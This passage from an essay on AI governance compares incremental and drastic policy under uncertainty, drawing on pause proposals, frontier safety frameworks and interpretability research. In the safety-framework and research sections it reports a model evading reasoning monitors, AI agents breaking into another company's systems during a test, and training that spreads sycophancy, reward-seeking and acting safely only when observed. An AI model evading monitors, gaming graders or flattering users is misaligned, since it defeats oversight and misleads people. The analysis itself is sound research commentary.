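They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, for a chatbot to damage the mental health of 100 users, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 of its replies to each. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, and they might not be, since a single hidden aim could produce all of them. If one predictor in a million had such an aim, R would be at least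 one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that C should also be small, because training never rewards harmful consequences and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors. But they acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly, and that experiments could show that R is too large but could not, on their own, prove that it is small. The proof takes only a few lines if C is assumed to have a limit, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on these two numbers. The paper also specifies what the labelling software must do but does not supply a finished algorithm. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by poor data, or agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. The paper usefully replaces a vague question with two narrower ones, but it provides far less understanding than Sweden's planners had of driving on the right.

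Yudkowsky doubts that any such guarantee can work, because AI systems are always used in conditions that differ from those they were trained in. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this objection by defining safety relative to the best estimate the data support. They accept that it is a separate question whether this estimate includes the real hazards.

The British research agency ARIA has changed course on a related plan. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that the programme would expand its general verification tools and drop its plan to fund specialised AI systems. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026),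 Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and turned to making society more resilient, starting with verified software for cybersecurity. AI agents may make such software much cheaper to produce. However, verifying a firewall is far easier than verifying the AI that wrote it, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

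### Do drastic remedies share the ignorance they respond to?

An incrementalist can object that these remedies, like the danger, are large changes that are poorly understood, and Braybrooke and Lindblom had no method for such changes. Nobody has tried to track every advanced chip while restricting a whole field of research, perhaps for decades. The halt might drive development into secret state projects or lead to a war over enforcement. A council of two governments would also have few of the independent watchdogs that Lindblom described.

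A version of the same objection applies to verified safety. Somebody has to specify the harm before the guardrail can prevent it, which brings back part of the synoptic requirement that people settle their values first. Bengio and colleagues call choosing which harm to specify a very difficult question and leave it to the designers.

Proponents of a halt can reply that its effects are better understood than those of superintelligence. Under Dahl and Lindblom's 1953 definition, a large step into well-known territory can still be incremental. A world that stops training larger models stays fairly close to the present one, while superintelligence has no precedent. Scher and colleagues point to precedents for parts of their treaty in nuclear inspections, export controls and limits on publishing nuclear research. They also deny that leaving things alone is the cautious choice, because on the present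 course between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made.

Governments could also lift a mistaken halt, whereas they could not undo a mistaken superintelligence. This is the proponents' best point, but it holds only if the halt adds less risk of irreversible harm than it removes. A halt that cut the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI by 5 percentage points would reduce the total risk if it added 1 point through war or entrenched dictatorship, but increase it if it added 6. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the reduction or the added risk.

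Scher and colleagues answer part of the objection by proposing to reach the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments could then learn from inspecting a few facilities before they tried to inspect them all. But this is in tension with the warning against pausing later, because chips spread and algorithms improve during the stages.

OpenAI proposed a more gradual arrangement on 30 November, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Leading developers would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new level. The limits could loosen as confidence grew. These steps resemble the incremental changes Lindblom described, but each one would rely on safeguards tested on a weaker system continuing to work on a stronger one,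 and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether they would.

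## The view that AI governance moves between contexts as capabilities advance

A limit that loosens as confidence grows makes sense only if the right way to govern AI can change over time. Several writers think, more generally, that small steps suit the AI systems people use now but may not suit later ones, so governments should prepare for large decisions while they make small ones. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, for example, distinguishes "really good LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots) from "the future systems", which would need a radically different policy.

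Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects AI policy to consist mostly of many decisions that institutions revise as the facts change. One reason is that expert opinion on technical rules changes. Two or three years ago, most AI safety specialists wanted developers to include alignment research in a model's training data so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out because it can teach a model to evade safety measures. If a law had required developers to include it, they would now have to do something many specialists consider a mistake.

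Lindblom would have agreed with all of this. But Watney warns that there may not be a decade for trial and error, and that institutions may have to learn the same lessons in a few years. One suggestion is to have two or three organisations work on the same task with different methods, as the US military research agency DARPA does. Three two-year trials take six years in sequence but two years side by side, though none can then draw on the results of the others. Watney does not want capable institutions to be "staid and incrementalist", and thinks policymakers should be ready within a couple of years to support measures that would seem radical today.

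### Building capacity before the large decisions

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn this view into a strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up their ability to regulate well later. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI could bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to limit its risks and share its benefits.
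- A technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

The timing of the strategy depends on the fourth assumption. If a government needs four years to hire experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers, but clear evidence of danger arrives only one year before it has to act, it must start three years before that evidence arrives.

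Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They expect these measures to place little burden on developers. For example, a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

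They oppose detailed rules at this stage because governments are bad at predicting technology and find old rules hard to abandon. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Deregulation can close off options too. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock thought the ban was a bad idea partly because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023) that it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace it with a federal law.

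Critics could reply that a government with more capacity to intervene will intervene too soon, or use its powers against political enemies. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk, although those powers would be useful in the kind of sudden catastrophe that worries them. They had seen the Department of War use measures meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic, in what they regarded as a contract dispute. Their strategy would therefore give a government better information in an emergency, but not necessarily the power to act on it quickly.

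Their argument about money is weaker. They say governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the expense. The same reasoning would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, so it gives officials no way to choose among them. Money also may not be the main obstacle. Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests frontier models, could do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan for about $84 million a year, and blames the shortfall on inertia and low political interest.

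Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. Governments might have to regulate in earnest if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. If progress levelled off, most of the preparation would be unnecessary. They do not specify what a government could measure to tell which of these was happening.

### How a decision changes context

Research can move a decision to a different context by raising understanding. The clearest sign of this would be developers publishing forecasts of what a model will do before they train it, and outside testers finding that the forecasts were right. Rival experts' estimates of the danger would also move closer together.

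Understanding can also fall, even while research continues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI checks that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so Astra is harder to monitor. When testers instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

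When AI progress speeds up, each release can bring a larger change. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of model capabilities. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change of pace in April 2024. Suppose progress rises from 8 points a year to 15 while a company releases a model every six months. Each release would then add 7.5 points instead of 4. The company could return to 4-point steps by releasing models more often, but it would then have about three months to learn from each one.

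An observer would also need to know what the models are doing, because an index score does not measure social change. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. A rising share of research done by AI, with no improvement in oversight, would suggest that decisions about new models were moving towards the context of wars and crises.

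A pause would reduce the scale of change, at least while it lasted. The largest training runs would stop growing, and the best models inside companies would stay close to those already on sale. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligence safe may take many years. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His alternative includes a speed limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this limit as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people.

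The effect of a pause depends on what it covers. If companies stopped training for two years but kept improving their algorithms at the rate Scher and colleagues assumed, a training run after the pause would achieve as much as one that used nine times the computation before it. The first release after such a pause could be an unusually large step.

A crisis can force a large policy step without any change in the technology. Watney borrows the idea of punctuated equilibrium from political science, in which little happens for long stretches and then a great deal happens at once. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA, DARPA and a national programme of support for education. In such a case, decisions would move from small changes to large ones while understanding stayed low. The sign would be a legislature passing within weeks a measure it had ignored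 for years, perhaps knowing no more than before about whether it would work.

Watney wants well-examined proposals ready for such a moment, so that legislators do not have to choose between panic and rules written by industry. AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* similarly expects governments to keep their current policies until mounting risks force a change. It calls contingency plans crucial and notes that nobody has them in place.

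### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Such commitments are meant to help people recognize a change of context before a crisis makes it obvious. Winter and Bullock recommend that regulators write rules in the same form, so that a requirement takes effect only when a specific condition is met.

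AI companies adopted the idea first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 paired capability levels with safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Other companies wrote their own frameworks, and these became a basis for California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the frameworks share, among other things, conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, procedures for updating the policy and an intention to test models hard enough not to underestimate their capabilities.

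In terms of the four contexts, such a commitment lets a company keep taking small steps until a test suggests that the next one might be large. It also lets officials and developers agree on a response while the danger is still hypothetical and no product is waiting for release.

### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. The company may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

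In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. While still uncertain, it moved testing into isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the model's files, stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

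Astra later got a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

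The rating required protection against people who might misuse Astra and against Astra acting without permission. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and trained it to refuse harmful requests more often. The company also added monitors that can stop a task, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

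The framework clearly led OpenAI to act differently on suspicion, before anyone had proof. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, because "sufficiently" is not defined by a number. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone making 20 attempts would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower, since software outside the model also screens requests, but OpenAI did not publish an overall estimate with the decision.

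The company also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework while Astra neared the Critical level. A revision at that point can reflect what the company has honestly learned or be a convenient way to loosen a rule, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

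### Choosing a threshold before understanding the danger

In the breach named in Constantin's title, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating, so the requirement did not cover the models behind this serious incident. The deeper problem is that whoever set the threshold had to guess which capabilities would be dangerous, and in what circumstances, before any model had them.

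Anthropic has changed the thresholds in its policy several times. According to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for weapons development and split its AI research threshold into two levels in March 2025, then rewrote its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. In April 2026 it clarified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers could have taken to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The two can differ a lot. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from additional computing power, doubling the researchers' output would speed up progress by only 50 per cent.

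One remedy is a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy called for tests that would show a model was approaching a dangerous level while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective scale away. A year later the company acknowledged that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Even if they could, a sixfold margin would last only about nine months if effective scale grew tenfold a year, far less than the years Winter and Bullock think governments need to prepare.

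Tests also become less useful as models improve. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs a test the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by such upper limits on risk, and suggests using unsolved problems instead of tests with known answers. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

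By November, that judgement rested on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast gives earlier warning, but outsiders can't rerun a forecast as a second laboratory can rerun a test.

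Legal thresholds have the same weakness and are slower to change. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, since an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law. They concede that this gives unelected officials more power.

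Another approach is to require evidence at every step, not only after a trigger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would make a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications.

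Shared limits of the kind OpenAI proposed in November also need a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which trains models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying within a limit based only on pretraining loss.

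### Government action in 2026

Governments have no such framework for their own decisions, but four measures from 2026 give some idea of which contexts they are working in.

| Measure | Understanding of its effects | Change it made |
|---|---|---|
| US order on voluntary access to models before release | Limited, with similar agreements as a guide | Small |
| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Low | Brief for users, larger for developers |
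| Proposed Manchester Compact | Low, if it becomes binding | None so far |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Moderate, with Cold War precedents | Small |

The American order, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. Federal evaluators already tested some models under agreements with developers. The order is a fairly clear case of incremental politics because it modestly extended that practice and would give officials more information for later decisions.

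The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models is harder to place. The Commerce Department used export controls to force it on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July. Officials had no similar case to learn from. The change was small for users, who could turn to other models for those 19 days. But developers learned that the government could take a model off the market at short notice, using powers designed for exports. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare* describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If that is right, a voluntary order and a temporary restriction together produced a much larger change than either would have alone.

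The government took a drastic step first, using an existing power, while the capacity to judge such steps was still being developed. This was roughly the reverse of what Winter and Bullock had recommended two months earlier.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November, and Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact would be a small step if it only stated principles, but it could be a very large one if it obliged countries to stop AI from improving itself without human direction, a rule that nobody has experience of enforcing.

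The United States announced its dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit in September. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a reasonable guide to what such a channel can do. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, so the change remains small.

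Most of this supports the view that governments are still taking small steps, but only weakly, because governments with many competing interests tend to take small steps regardless of the technology. The withdrawal is more informative. The same administration issued a voluntary order and forced two models off the market within a month, so AI policy may change contexts with very little notice.

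## How well the effects of AI and of AI policy are understood

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, officials had at least three things to judge: how the models worked inside, what they would do when people used them, and what effects withdrawing them would have. Braybrooke and Lindblom's understanding axis combines all three, but decision-makers may understand one well and another poorly. Microsoft could be fairly sure that a five-turn limit would stop its Bing chatbot's erratic long conversations, without knowing what went wrong inside the model. Conversely, a welfare office may use a scoring formula that fits on one page and still be surprised by how claimants respond to it.

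### How a model works inside

A language model is a neural network, made up largely of neurons, which are small units that each compute a number and pass it on. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these units do. For several years, many of them thought that studying neurons one at a time would fail. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a type called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the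 individual neurons.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had previously accepted the standard view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on flaws in Inception v1's design and on weak tools. With later design improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function if their positive and negative outputs are counted separately.

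Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but other research supports parts of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated inputs about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

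Knowing what each neuron does is still far from enough to explain a decision, because so many neurons take part. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one moment. A pseudonymous researcher tested this on 23 open models by switching off the weakest neurons until the models' predictions became slightly worse (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). By this measure, larger models are sparser but take more work to explain. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

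*MIT Technology Review* also quoted sceptics, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because Hilton was estimating how much of a model people have explained, while Cammarata's figure is for how many of its parts have a single main job.

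*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a model's neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but that they help auditors find behaviours that researchers have deliberately hidden in the model. It also found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, seem to hide the knowledge instead. A regulator who saw only the model's answers might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

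### What a model will do when deployed

Many of a model's habits come from reinforcement learning, which can make a trait more common even though nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, the equation reduces to

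change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and s

The variable s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. If 40 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes flattering answers 1.15 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely, flattery rises to 46 per cent. The covariance of w and s is the difference, 0.06. Flattery would rise even if the step rewarded only accuracy, as long as the accurate answers happened to be more flattering.

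Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with an answer that someone had supposedly suggested, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Following suggestions had earned more reward in training than guessing would have, because a blind guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time.

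The equation tracked this change closely, but calculating w requires the model from both before and after the training step, so the equation explains a change that has already happened. To predict the change, developers would have to know in advance which traits correlate with reward. That is easy when researchers plant the suggestions themselves, but much harder for a trait nobody has thought to measure.

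Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait spread. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as working out what the grader will reward. If a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts over 10 tasks, a habit that helps with only one task gets about 1,000 chances to be rewarded. If the same attempts are spread over 100 tasks, that habit gets only about 100 chances, while a strategy that works on all of them still gets 10,000.

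The researchers verified the framework across several training pipelines and models. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis about variety from a toy mathematical model. Neither shows how strong the effect is in the largest commercial training runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to those runs by studying OpenAI's o3. Its researchers took versions of the model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader wanted. This suggests that training can increase reward-seeking in a large model, but the study did not compare more and less varied training, so it does not directly test van der Weij's prediction.

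Good traits can also generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, and the improvement carried over to most of more than 50 separate benchmarks. However, good scores do not always mean good behaviour. In experiments reported in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a model's ordinary performance could hold steady or improve while a hidden shortcut, such as acting safely only in test-like situations, became more common. Developers deciding whether to release a model need a principled account of how an agent's training determines what it does in unfamiliar environments. The field lacks one, which is why Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training pipelines in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

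### What a policy will bring about

Researchers have measured the effects of some AI rules. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, partly because more people there began using tools that get around internet blocks.

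New York City's law on hiring software is harder to judge. Since July 2023, employers who use such software to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. A team led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether it applies to them, so the team could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. It was even harder to tell whether the law had reduced discrimination.

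The effects of frontier AI laws are also hard to measure because the laws are meant to prevent rare events. Suppose there would be four serious incidents a year on average without such a law. Even if the law did nothing, chance alone would produce two or fewer in its first year about 24 per cent of the time, so a count of two would be weak evidence that the law worked. California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers to report incidents, so the recorded number could rise while the real number fell. A legislature could reduce this reporting problem by collecting reports for a year before the other requirements took effect, but that would delay those requirements by a year.

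The effects of a rule also depend on what models can do by the time it applies, so officials would have to predict AI progress even if they understood perfectly how companies respond to regulation.

### Forecasts as a measure of foresight

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

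| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
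| AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd, who was more bullish than most, underestimated the FrontierMath result by 62 percentage points with three months still to go. The superforecasters' error on revenue was much smaller, about $10 billion, though the companies passed the forecast figure five months early. Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. Forecasters doubted whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so they guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. They also misread test scores, because a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

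The errors ran in both directions. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds that four of five prominent predictions failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But these five were picked because they were bold, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

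Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. They predicted AI's effect on the economy better than its progress in mathematics, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow. But these forecasts covered a period in which little changed, and it would be riskier to rely on the forecasters to predict when a large change will happen.

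Predicting what will happen is also easier than predicting what difference a decision will make. A minister considering a licensing law needs two forecasts, one with the law and one without it. Only one of those situations will occur, so nobody can check the accuracy of the other forecast.

### Whether understanding is keeping up

Understanding of AI could improve and still fall behind AI capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were designed for. If AI can speed up alignment research this way, understanding may grow along with capabilities. However, the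 agents could measure their progress against existing tests for each problem. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Jan Betley argues that researchers lack good concepts even for describing models, and there is no existing test for whether a new concept is the right one. Chen and colleagues also say it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole.

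Forecasts offer one way to measure it. Each year, forecasters could predict the abilities and faults of the next models, and a simple extension of past trends could serve as a baseline. A standard skill score compares the two:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' error ÷ baseline error)

If forecasters miss by 10 points one year when the baseline misses by 20, their skill is 0.5. If they miss by 15 the next year and the baseline misses by 50, their skill rises to 0.7. They understand AI better, but their predictions are less accurate because AI has become harder to predict. A government deciding how large a step to take should give more weight to the 15-point error than to the skill score.

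Audits could provide a similar measure for a model's inner workings. One team would plant hidden behaviours in a series of increasingly capable models, and another would spend the same number of hours searching each model for them. If the share found stayed stable or rose, understanding of faults of that kind would be roughly keeping pace with capability. The result might not extend to faults that arise on their own, or to a model that works against the auditors. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which suggests that developers can't assume the share would even stay stable.

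### Disagreement about values

Better measurement will settle some disputes about AI, but not disputes about values. Suppose everyone accepted that delaying a powerful medical model by five years would cut the risk that it causes a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would also delay treatments that could save a million lives. Someone with a fatal illness and someone thinking mainly of future generations could reasonably disagree about whether to delay it. More research could make the figures more precise, but could not settle how to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the delay in treatment.

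Jagadeesh and colleagues treated corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, as one of the beneficial traits to train for. Laboratory experiments can show whether training produces it, but not whose corrections an AI system should accept when its developer, its user and a government disagree.

Disputes usually mix disagreement about effects with disagreement about values. People who oppose the open release of models may expect more misuse than its supporters do, or may care less about preventing a few companies from controlling the technology. Asking both sides which findings would change their minds helps tell these apart. If they can name some, research may bring them closer together; otherwise, a legislature will probably have to bargain.

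## Whether AI problems change gradually or in jumps

Officials who cannot forecast AI well might still manage with small steps under Dror's condition that each year's problems, and the tools for dealing with them, stay much like the last year's. AI could meet this condition in some respects and fail it in others, because the inputs to AI development (such as computing power), models' performance on tests, and the problems governments face can each change gradually or abruptly.

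When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the model behind it was only slightly better than models that developers could already pay to use. But ChatGPT was free and anyone could type a question into it, so within weeks schools had to decide what to do about homework written by software. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. The schools' problem appeared suddenly, although neither the computing power behind AI models nor the models' test scores had jumped.

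### Approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assumption behind Google DeepMind's safety plans called approximate continuity. It holds that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort increase, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities improve over time. If a company's research effort grew a hundredfold in a month, its models could improve enormously in that time without violating it. Governments need a stronger kind of continuity, in which capabilities also improve gradually over time, because their budgets, hearings and elections follow the calendar.

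DeepMind's approach depends on the assumption that AI capabilities improve gradually, because its researchers want to test safety methods on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next one. They also want to prepare only for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. If any capability could appear at any time, they think adequate protection would cost too much to be feasible. They can accept some surprises if these are rare, stay within a narrow skill, and do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step.

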